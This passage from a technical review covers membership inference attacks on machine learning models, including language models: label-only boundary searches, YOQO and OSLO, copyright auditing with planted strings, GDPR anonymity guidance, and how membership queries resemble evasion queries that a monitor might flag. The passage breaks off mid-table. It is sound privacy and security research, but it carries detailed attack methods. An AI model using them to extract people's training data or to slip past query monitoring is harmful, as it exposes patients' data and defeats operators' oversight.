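A fairer test uses texts that the developer set aside at random before training. On such a split, Meeus and colleagues found that both older and newer attacks did little better than guessing against Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Random splits also have a weakness because web texts repeat one another. In earlier work that the review cites, about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. Removing the overlapping texts can leave an unusual set of non-members. After strict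 filtering, the word-count classifier reached 0.86 on code from GitHub.

These failures left open whether language models leak little or the attacks were too weak. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so members and non-members came from the same population. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target.

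In the main test, the researchers trained each model once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. However, when all sizes trained on the same amount of text, larger models were more vulnerable. Repeated training also helped the attacker. One small model had an AUC of 0.620 after a single pass over its data, and 0.744 when it instead made two passes over half as much. For many individual texts, however, the attack's prediction was close to random and could change if the researchers changed the random order of training.

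More recent tests broadly confirm that the signal is weak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date, until a word-count classifier scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these compares the model's loss on a text with the text's compressed size. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by as much as 0.42, more than the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat guessing.

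Banaei and colleagues also matched documents by how well the model predicted them before the experiment. The compression attack then scored only 0.517, and no attack without a reference model exceeded 0.57. Some of the success in *OLMo-Detect* may therefore come from members that were already easier to predict, although the two studies also used different documents.

With a good reference model, the attack did better than Hayes and colleagues' results would suggest:

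| Reference model | AUC for documents inserted once |
|---|---|
| None (average probability only) | 0.519 |
| Public version from before the final stage | 0.603 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
| The twin | 0.767 |

No outside attacker would have the twin, and few could reproduce the full training data for the retrained model. With the twin still as reference, dividing each score by its estimated noise raised the true positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. About 89% of the average effect remained after the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant, although the AUC fell to 0.697. The experiment covers only one model and the last 50 billion of its roughly 4 trillion training tokens, so it provides little evidence about documents used earlier.

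*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for an attack with full access to the model. The attack changes the weights slightly so that the model predicts a text less well, then measures how much the model's internal values change. But the results are weak evidence about ordinary training data, because the researchers had first trained the models further on the members to make them memorise these texts. The non-members were also facts from after the model's original training or questions with wrong answers, so an attack could do well by telling old facts from new ones, or true answers from false ones.

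### Can an attack prove that a model used a text?

Writers, newspapers and image libraries have sued AI developers for training on their work, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that it cannot serve as such evidence. A court would need to know how often the attack gives a positive result for a text the developer did not use. To measure that, the accuser would have to retrain the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and could not afford the training if they did.

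The usual substitute is to run the attack on texts published after the model's cutoff. As the word-count classifier showed, those texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to membership. An accuser can reduce these differences by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. But this comparison covers only a short period, and the developer may have collected that particular source much earlier.

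Another proposal compares a published work with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A developer removes every Harry Potter book from the training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. The model would still give the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because publication led other people to write about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

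Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often mistake non-members for members when those non-members resemble a real member. An accused developer could demonstrate these errors in court to discredit the auditor.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested how near-copies affect LiRA, using news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different forms. They fine-tuned a language model on some of these articles and set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. When an article was absent from the training data but a near-copy was present, LiRA classified it as a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the error rate stayed at about 1% to 2%. After the closest copies were removed and the model was retrained, looser copies still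 caused false positives in more than 90% of cases, with the threshold set for a 5% rate.

Paraphrases had far less effect, with false accusations in 10% of cases at the same nominal rate. This dependence on wording can also protect a developer who did use a text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that a developer could train on paraphrases of a protected work, which would make existing attacks unreliable as evidence.

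Liu and colleagues could still tell reliably whether the training data contained some version of an article, with an AUC of 0.98. Detecting some version of a medical record may be enough to harm a patient, since a near-copy of Alice's record is probably another record of Alice. But a copyright case can depend on which version was in the training data, because the developer may have had a licence for one outlet's version and not for another's.

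#### Planted records and collections

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from text that the owner planted before the developer collected the data. Suppose a newspaper picks one of 1,000 random strings, hides it in an article's web page and keeps the other 999 private. After the model's release, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the developer did not use the page, the model cannot depend on which string the newspaper picked, so the published one has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top ten. In general, for a string that ranks among the top k of N,

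false positive rate ≤ k / N

This method needs no retraining and no knowledge of the other training data. It requires that nobody else copies the string into their own pages, and it cannot help with articles that the developer collected before the newspaper began using it. Developers may also strip hidden or random-looking text from pages. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planted signals that human readers and automated scanners would not notice, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing.

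Watermarks work in a similar way. The owner uses a secret key to favour certain words when writing the text, then checks whether the model's output favours them too. Zhang and colleagues also accept long passages that a model reproduces word for word as evidence, since this would hardly happen by chance. However, many texts that a developer used will never appear in the model's output, as in the extraction test by Hayes and colleagues.

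An owner with many works can combine weak evidence from each. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that training had included one document from each pair, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the public earlier version of the model as reference, this took 87 pairs. The coin tosses make the comparison fair, a protection that an owner who picks unused texts afterwards lacks. When 13 unused scientific papers were compared with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. This happened because the model had trained on many other scientific papers, which raised the probability it gave to the unused ones too.

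### Audits by developers and regulators

A developer avoids Zhang and colleagues' problem because it knows which records it used and can set others aside at random, so it can measure an attack's false positive rate directly. It would run the attack to find out how much the finished model leaks and about whom. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the computation needed by running many experiments inside a single training run, including tests with planted records. Its attacks could not usefully detect ordinary data that the researchers had added only once or a few times.

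Hospitals often lack the staff for such an audit. In a test published in July 2026, Eniolade asked whether AI agents could carry one out from a written specification. The agents received patient data and a model that predicted either breast cancer or deaths in intensive care. They had to write all the code themselves within 40 turns. For the membership test, they trained four shadow models and measured how accurately the resulting attack separated members from non-members. Three other tests covered evasion and the reliability of the model's probabilities.

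Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 and cost $27. Its failures included an arithmetic mistake and an empty report. This kind of audit is cheap, but its specification limits what it can find. The specification scores the membership attack only by average accuracy and combines the four results into one number, so strong resistance to evasion can offset a privacy leak in the final score.

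In the European Union, the outcome of such tests can affect whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a model, because the regulation covers personal data but not anonymous data. Developers therefore have good reason to argue that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, the board concluded that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and told authorities to judge each model separately.

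Under the test for anonymity described in Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, taking into account methods such as membership inference, and queries must not yield such data either. In webinar slides, the EDPB (2025) listed resistance to membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training text among the evidence a developer can offer. The word "insignificant" does not set a numerical threshold. A developer who reports an average attack accuracy close to guessing has not shown that the risk is insignificant for the most unusual patients.

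On 7 July 2026, the board adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. The guidelines would replace general guidance from 2014. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026), the draft adds an element on identifying people through inference. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with the data. If authorities apply that reasoning to models, a hospital's model might count as anonymous for a company that sees only its final answers, but not for one that also has the confidence scores and thousands of similar patient records.

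## How do attacks work when the model returns only a label?

An operator can return only the predicted class, which blocks attacks that read confidence scores. The answer for Alice's record is then "will return to hospital" whether the model gave that class a probability of 0.98 or 0.55. An attacker can recover some of the hidden information by making small changes to the record, as an evasion attacker does, and measuring how large they must be before the answer changes.

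### The gap attack

Calling every correctly classified record a member takes one query per record and no scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack. Its advantage equals the accuracy gap, so on equal numbers of members and non-members,

accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

If a model classifies all of its training records and 90% of other records correctly, an attack that calls every correctly classified record a member is right 55% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But it calls 90% of non-members members, so its positive results are weak evidence of membership. To do better, an attacker has to find differences among the records that the model classifies correctly, which takes more queries.

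### Why distance signals membership

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measure a record's distance from the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the record. This distance is often larger for members. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) uses the same approach.

In a simple model, this distance contains the same information as the confidence score. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. For a record in the predicted class,

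distance from the boundary = log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights and is the same for every record. The top of the fraction is the conversion that LiRA applies to confidence scores. Alice's probability of 0.98 gives 3.89, so if ‖w‖ is 2, her record lies 1.95 units from the boundary. An attacker who can measure distances can therefore rank records exactly as the hidden scores would. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so for them the relationship is only approximate.

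Training makes a model more confident on its training records, which tends to push the decision boundary away from them. In the most overfitted of Li and Zhang's six CIFAR-10 models, the average change needed to alter the predicted label was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. Counting the changed pixels worked less well, giving an AUC of 0.74 on another of the models, compared with 0.90 for Euclidean distance.

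Li and Zhang also estimated a lower bound on each image's distance, using a method that does not depend on an evasion attack. The average bound was higher for members than for non-members in 23 of the 24 models they tested, but the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1036 against 0.1032 in one CIFAR-10 model.

### Searching for the boundary

Both teams took their search from evasion research. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed a method that finds a nearby misclassified point using only labels. It has four stages:

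1. Find any point with a different label, for example by blending an image with more and more random noise until the model misclassifies it.
2. Approach the boundary along the straight line between that point and the original record, halving the remaining interval with each query.
3. Query many random points close to the boundary, and use their labels to estimate which direction leads most directly across it.
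4. Take a step in that direction, then return to the second stage and approach the boundary again from the new point.

Each round usually ends closer to the original record than the one before. Suppose the model uses only two features, and Alice's record lies at (0, 0) after rescaling. The model's label changes when three times the first feature plus four times the second exceeds 10. The true distance from her record to this boundary is 2, but the attacker does not know that.

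The attacker first finds that the model gives a different answer at (5, 0). Repeatedly halving the interval between that point and Alice's record leads to a boundary point at about (3.3, 0), so the first estimate of the distance is 3.3. From the labels of nearby points, the attacker learns that the most direct way across the boundary is diagonal, 0.6 units along the first feature for every 0.8 along the second. A step of 3.3 units in that direction reaches about (5.3, 2.7). The line from there back to Alice's record crosses the boundary at (2, 1), 2.2 units from her record. One more round reduces the estimate to 2.1.

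The attacker needs a threshold to interpret the distance. Choquette-Choo and colleagues run the same search on a shadow model, whose members they know, and choose the threshold that best separates its members from its non-members. If that threshold is 1.3, the attacker calls Alice a member and Bob, whose record is at a distance of 0.6, a non-member.

Li and Zhang show that an attacker can also set a threshold without a shadow model or any similar data. They generated 100 images of random pixels, which were certainly not in the training data, and measured how far each lay from the target model's decision boundary. Thresholds between the 30th and 80th percentiles of these distances worked about equally well. Someone who has the record and can query the model can therefore run the attack without any other patients' data.

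Real images have thousands of pixel values, so the search takes far more queries than the example suggests. HopSkipJump queries 100 nearby points in its first round and more in later ones. On one CIFAR-10 model, Chen and colleagues reached a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. An older search, Boundary Attack, reached only 2.78 after 1,000 queries. Li and Zhang allowed up to 15,000 queries per record with HopSkipJump and 7,000 with QEBA, a related search that needs fewer queries to estimate the direction. Most of these queries are slightly altered copies of one another, a pattern that a monitor can look for.

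### Shifted, rotated and noisy copies

An attacker can also test how stable a label is without searching for the decision boundary. In the augmentation attack, Choquette-Choo and colleagues query an image and shifted or rotated copies of it, then record which ones the model classifies correctly. The more copies keep the right label, the more likely the image is to have been in the training set. The attacker then uses these results to predict membership with an attack model trained on a shadow model's outputs.

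The rotation version needs three queries, one for the original and one for a copy turned in each direction. Shifting by one pixel takes five queries, and shifting by two takes nine. The size of the change matters because very small changes rarely alter any answer, and very large ones make the model misclassify members and non-members alike. On CIFAR-10, the attack was more accurate than the gap attack for rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels, by 3 to 4 percentage points with the best settings.

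The augmentation attack works much better if the developer also trained the model on shifted copies of its images. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images, with and without copies shifted by up to five pixels. The copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made both the score-based attack and the boundary attack less accurate. But they made the augmentation attack more accurate than before, and more accurate than the score-based attack was on the model trained without copies. The model had learned to recognise the shifted versions of its training images as well as the originals.

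The attacker has to guess what kind of altered copies the developer trained the model on. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) found the same with LiRA, which uses the model's scores. Querying ten altered copies helped the attack when the model had trained on copies of that kind and weakened it when the model had not.

For tabular records such as patient data, where shifts and rotations make little sense, Choquette-Choo and colleagues add random noise to the numbers or flip some of the yes-or-no features, then measure how often the model's label stays correct. In a simple model, this rate depends directly on the record's distance from the boundary, so it works as a rough substitute for the full search.

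Li and Zhang's transfer attack works without sending Alice's record to the target. The attacker sends other, similar records, trains a shadow model on the labels the target returns, and guesses that Alice's record was in the training data if the shadow model's loss on it is below a threshold. Records with a low loss on the target tend to have a lower loss on the shadow model too. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. On CIFAR-100 and a set of faces, where the attacker had fewer images to send, it was no better than the gap attack.

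### How accurate are label-only attacks?

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their attacks with a score-based attack that used the model's full list of probabilities. The last column gives results for the boundary attack on the two image sets and for the noise attack, with 10,000 queries per record, on the others.

| Data | Gap attack | Score-based attack | Boundary or noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
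| CIFAR-100 images | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Income records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the scores therefore lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The augmentation attack was weaker, with 84.6% on CIFAR-100 and 53.9% on MNIST. A combined attack did best on both image sets, with 89.2% and 58.7%. It measured the boundary distance of shifted copies as well as the original.

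However, most of these models were heavily overfitted. The gap attack's 83.5% on CIFAR-100 means that training accuracy was 67 percentage points above test accuracy. Only the MNIST model, with a gap of about 6 points, is within the 10-point limit that Jebreel and colleagues propose, and no attack on it reached 60%. The score-based attack in the table is also older and weaker than LiRA, so the comparison doesn't show that the best attacks would work as well with labels as with scores.

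The label-only attacks differ greatly in how many queries they send:

| Attack | Queries to the target for each record |
|---|---|
| Gap | 1 |
| Rotated copies | 3 |
| Shifted copies | 5 or 9 at the most useful settings |
| Random noise | Under 300 for a rough measure; 10,000 in the tests on tables |
| Boundary distance | About 2,500 to match the score-based attack on CIFAR-10 |
| Boundary distance with shifted copies | About 12,500 |
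| Transfer | None for the record itself, but one for each record used to train the shadow model |

At the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues used, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. An attacker can also stop much earlier, because even a poor estimate of the distance tends to be larger for members. Li and Zhang's boundary attack had an AUC of 0.82 on an overfitted CIFAR-10 model and 0.93 on a CIFAR-100 one after 131 queries, and its performance levelled off after about 2,500. With fewer than 300 queries, Choquette-Choo and colleagues got better results from random noise than from the boundary search. *OSLO* (2024) reduces the label-only attack to a single query.

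Language models that return only text need a different method, because an attacker cannot change a sentence by a fraction of a word. One such attack is PETAL, from *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025). *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) explains that PETAL estimates the hidden token probabilities from how close in meaning the model's tokens are to those in the text being tested. The PETAL paper also reports tests of three other label-only attacks, which scored close to guessing in most cases.

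### When distance fails

A single distance threshold has the same weakness as a single loss threshold, because some typical records lie far from the decision boundary even if the model never trained on them, and some unusual members lie close to it. Xu and Tan (2023) examined how much this matters in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* and found two further problems.

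Earlier tests of the boundary attack included misclassified records. The attack gives these records a distance of zero and labels them non-members, just as the gap attack does, so part of its success comes from the accuracy gap. Xu and Tan repeated the test using only correctly classified images, where the gap attack can do no better than guessing. The boundary attack's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, and from 0.70 to 0.63 on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 50,000 images.

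The search can also give different distances for the same image. Xu and Tan ran HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 images per dataset. For 64 of the CIFAR-10 images and 118 of the CIFAR-100 images, the distances varied by at least a tenth of their average. The random starting point can fall in any of the wrong classes, and the search may settle on the boundary with that class even when another class is closer. To prevent this, Xu and Tan start a search towards every class and drop the less promising searches along the way. Their method came within 10% of the shortest known distance for 199 of 200 images, compared with 107 for the ordinary search.

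To deal with easy non-members, they compare each image with its neighbours. They measure the distance for the original image and for four copies, each shifted by one pixel, then calculate

relative distance = distance of the original − average distance of the shifted copies

Suppose Alice's scan was in the training data and Carol's was not. Alice's scan lies 2 units from the decision boundary, and its shifted copies lie 1.2 units away on average. Carol's lies 2.5 units away, and its copies average 2.4. Distance alone makes Carol's scan look more like a member than Alice's. Subtracting the copies' average distance from the scan's own distance gives 0.8 for Alice and 0.1 for Carol, which correctly ranks Alice's scan as the more likely member.

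These are Xu and Tan's results for correctly classified images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary distance | 0.629 | 0.0% | 0.672 | 0.2% |
| Relative distance with the improved search | 0.715 | 1.4% | 0.723 | 0.6% |

The relative distance is a clear improvement on average, but it identifies very few members with confidence. Each test set had only 500 members, so 1.4% is seven images and 0.6% is three. The method needs five searches per image and assumes that the shifted copies were not in the training data. Developers of image models often train on such copies, which would weaken the comparison and may make the augmentation attack the better choice.

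The boundary attack's high average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker can identify particular people. Judging by these tests, an attacker who gets only labels from a hospital's model has much weaker evidence that a particular patient's record was in the training data than LiRA can get from scores, although the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Does training against evasion increase leakage?

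If members lie farther from the boundary, a defence that moves the boundary away from training records could make them easier to identify. Adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion, moves the boundary this way by repeatedly generating evasion examples from the training records and training the model to classify them correctly.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six defences of this general kind. Three train on evasion examples, and the other three train on a calculated worst case for all small changes to a record. The table compares standard training with the defence that leaked most on each dataset.

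| Data | Attack accuracy, standard training | Attack accuracy, defended model | Increase in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 times |

The defences protected training images much better than other images. The defended CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of the evasion examples made from training images, but only 47% of those made from test images. Song and colleagues' attack used confidence scores, but an attacker could exploit this difference with labels alone. Calling an image a member if its evasion example kept the right label would be correct about 75% of the time, by the same formula as for the gap attack. The gap attack, which uses unaltered images, would be correct only about 56% of the time. However, Song and colleagues used the model's weights to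 generate their evasion examples, and an attacker without the weights would have to search for such examples through queries.

Models trained to withstand larger changes leaked more about their training data. As Song and colleagues raised the largest change that the CIFAR-10 model had to withstand from 2 to 4 and then 8 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, the attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.4% and then 75.7%. They also retrained models without selected images. This changed the defended model's confidence in those images more than the standard model's, so each training image had more influence on the defended model.

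The exceptions came from models that did not fit their training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the three worst-case defences reduced training accuracy from 100% to between 75% and 90%. Attacks on these models were right at most 52.7% of the time, which is less often than attacks on the standard model. When Song and colleagues used a similar defence on a smaller set of CIFAR-10 images, which the model could fit, the leakage increased again.

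Song and colleagues used a single confidence threshold for most of their tests, so their results could have reflected the weaknesses of that attack. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with LiRA and confirmed the main finding. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 34.2% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, they compared four versions:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on evasion examples | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
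|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Basic adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| TRADES-AWP | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% |

TRADES also trains the model to give similar answers to an image and its evasion example. The two AWP methods disturb the model's weights during training so that the finished model depends less on their exact values. Both resisted evasion better than basic adversarial training and leaked about half as much or less. A developer who needs protection against evasion can limit the privacy loss by choosing the method carefully. But none of the four leaked less than standard training on average, and the result for AWP varied widely between models.

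Li and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a model memorise many ordinary images that it would not memorise under standard training. It had little effect on images that the standard model had already memorised, because they were easy to identify anyway. In a hospital's model, the extra risk might therefore fall mostly on typical patients.

Basic adversarial training also widened the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy gap from about 7 to 17 percentage points, so overfitting probably explains part of the leak. The leak may be avoidable, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites work showing that models trained with differential privacy can also resist evasion. But Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a similar conflict with model inversion, an attack that reconstructs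 training images. The more a model resisted evasion, the more its training images leaked, both with recent privacy defences and with standard training methods. They leave open whether a practical defence can reduce this leakage without making evasion easier.

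## How alike are the queries of the two attacks?

A label-only attacker who measures how far Alice's record lies from the decision boundary sends much the same queries as an evasion attacker who wants to alter that record. Other membership inference attacks send quite different queries. The table compares what the operator of the target model would receive. The query counts come from published tests, except the count for transfer-based evasion. That count and the other columns are inferences from how the attacks work.

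| Attack | Queries for each record | Similarity between queries | Close to the decision boundary? | Do queries depend on earlier answers? | Does the attacker send the record itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference: boundary | About 130 to over 20,000 | Mostly near-copies of one record | Mostly | Yes, from round to round | Usually once, at the start |
| Membership inference: augmentation | 3 to about 10 | Shifted or rotated copies | Only by chance | No | Yes |
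| Membership inference: score-based | 1 to 18 | One query, or mirrored and shifted copies | Only by chance | No | Yes |
| Membership inference: one-query, label-only | 1 | No second query to compare | Near it or just across it | No | No, an altered copy |
| Evasion: query-based, using labels | About 1,000 to 20,000 | Mostly near-copies of one record | Mostly | Yes, from round to round | Usually once, at the start |
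| Evasion: transfer-based | 1 for each attempt | No second query to compare | Across it, if the attack works | No | No, an altered copy |

Recent score-based attacks still fit their row of the table. In the proxy attack from *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), the attacker trains shadow models and then queries the target with the record itself. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), Du, Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation. The operator would not notice this reduction, because the attacker trains the models elsewhere. Exceptions include a 2022 attack by Wen and colleagues, which sends altered records to make members and non-members easier to tell apart.

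### One search with two uses

Choquette-Choo et al. and Li and Zhang both borrowed their boundary search from evasion research. Li and Zhang also reused existing code, running HopSkipJump from a public library of evasion attacks and QEBA from its official release. Their method differs from evasion only after the search ends, when they use the size of the change to predict membership.

If an evasion attacker and a membership inference attacker start from the same scan with the same settings and random choices, the model receives identical images in the same order. This follows from the algorithm, although neither study recorded the two sequences of queries side by side. The evasion attacker keeps the altered scan and the membership inference attacker keeps the distance, but the operator cannot see which one the attacker wanted.

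The number of records queried may hint at which attack is under way. An evasion attacker might need to get only one altered insurance claim accepted, and can pick whichever claim is easiest to alter. A membership inference attacker has to test the particular people they are interested in. Testing 1,000 patients with 2,500 queries each would take 2.5 million queries and cost about $250 at the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues used. But a fraudster altering 1,000 claims would leave the same pattern.

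Some versions of the boundary attack also send queries that an evasion attacker has little reason to send. To set a threshold without a shadow model, Li and Zhang run 100 searches from images of random pixels. The attack that combines boundary distance with shifted copies runs several searches from almost identical images. An evasion attacker may also insist on one particular wrong answer, such as "low risk", while Li and Zhang accept any change of label. An operator could look for these differences, but they depend on choices that an attacker can easily change.

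The two attackers may also stop at different points. An evasion attacker can stop once the change is small enough to escape notice, but a membership inference attacker needs a distance to compare with a threshold, and a short search can mislead them about an individual record. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10. After 500 queries, the estimated distance from the boundary, on a normalised scale, was 0.57 for a non-member and 0.43 for a member. After 1,000 queries, the order had reversed, with estimates of 0.11 for the non-member and 0.49 for the member. Earlier tests showed that rough estimates can separate members from non-members on average, but an attacker interested in one patient has reason to keep searching.

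### Low confidence near the boundary

An operator can look at how confident the model is about each query as well as how similar the queries are. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, compared the top-1 scores (the highest probability the model gives to any class) of queries from a boundary attack with those of ordinary queries. The two distributions were clearly different.

The scores are low because a boundary search sends thousands of images near the decision boundary. On the boundary itself, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than 0.5. Most ordinary images lie farther away and get a higher score. The operator can calculate these scores even if the service returns only labels. Wu and colleagues did not plot evasion queries separately, but a label-only evasion attack that runs the same search should produce the same low scores.

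This comparison is evidence of a visible difference, but it doesn't test a detector or give a false positive rate. Ordinary queries on a real service may also be harder to classify than test images. For example, doctors might use a hospital's model mostly for borderline patients, whose top-1 scores would also be low.

Wu and colleagues report that the boundary attack uses over 20,000 queries per record, the augmentation attack over 10, and the gap attack and their own attack, YOQO, 1 each. The boundary attack figure is at the high end. When Li and colleagues retested two versions of that attack on three CIFAR-10 models, the best results took between 700 and 21,000 queries, depending on the model and the version.

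### How YOQO replaces the search with one query

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from a record, so in a small region nearby, the model's answer depends on whether it trained on that record. Wu and colleagues call this region the improvement area.

To test Alice's scan, a YOQO attacker looks for an altered copy in this area. Shadow models trained with her scan should classify the copy correctly, while those trained without it should get it wrong. The attacker then sends the copy to the target, and a correct label suggests that her scan was in the training data. The attacker searches for the copy much as an evasion attacker would, but sends all the intermediate queries to models on their own computer.

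The attack saves queries but requires more training. The stronger, "online" version uses 16 pairs of shadow models, and the attacker must train half of them anew for each record. As described, testing 1,000 patients would require training 16,000 models for individual records. The "offline" version uses only the 16 models trained without the record, which the attacker can reuse for other people. It keeps the altered copy close to the original, so that a model trained on the original would probably still respond to the copy in a similar way.

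Wu and colleagues measured each attack's accuracy on 250 members and 250 non-members:

| Data | Gap attack | Boundary attack | YOQO online | YOQO offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs | 54.1% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| House numbers | 63.1% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 71.8% |
| Location records | 70.9% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
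| Shopping records | 63.9% | 74.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |

On images, a single query was therefore about as accurate as the full boundary search, and on traffic signs it was more accurate. The results for tabular data were less consistent. Most of the models were heavily overfitted. The gap attack's result on CIFAR-10 implies that training accuracy was about 36 percentage points higher than test accuracy. Only the traffic-sign model, with an implied gap of about 8 points, is within the 10-point limit that Jebreel and colleagues propose.

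YOQO also detects signs of membership that distance from the boundary does not reveal. Wu and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members that all lay unusually far from the boundary. The boundary attack was right about 53% to 54% of the time, while YOQO's online version was right 61% to 65% of the time.

However, YOQO gives only a yes or no for each record, so the attacker cannot rank people and accuse only the most likely members. Changing a setting in the search raised precision but lowered the share of members found, and Wu and colleagues did not report results at very low false positive rates. Li and colleagues tested YOQO on three CIFAR-10 models at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it found 0.17% to 0.18% of members, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The boundary attacks did about as well, finding 0.17% to 0.19%.

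### When a failed evasion attack reveals membership

Evasion attackers can also avoid long searches on the target. In transfer-based evasion, the attacker alters an input until it fools their own model, whose weights they can inspect, and then sends it to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. The attacker doesn't need the target's answers to build the input, but can't be sure in advance that it will fool the target.

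*OSLO* turns this method into a membership test. The attacker trains two groups of models without Alice's scan, one to work out how to alter the scan and the other to check the result. The attacker increases the change step by step until the second group has almost no confidence in the correct class. A target that never trained on the scan should then misclassify it too. A correct label, which would be a failure for an evasion attacker, is the most informative answer here, because the OSLO attacker concludes from it that the scan was in the target's training data.

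The size of the change has to suit each image. When the researchers allowed the same maximum change for every image, as ordinary transfer-based attacks do, OSLO found 20.1% of members but also flagged 13% of non-members. Stopping as soon as the label changed on the checking models was no better, as it flagged 61.0% of members and 30.8% of non-members. Changing each image further, until confidence in the correct class fell below 1%, flagged 7.8% of members and 0.9% of non-members.

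The table shows the highest precision that each attack reached on a CIFAR-10 model while finding more than 1% of members. Half of the test images were members.

| Attack | Queries for each record | Precision |
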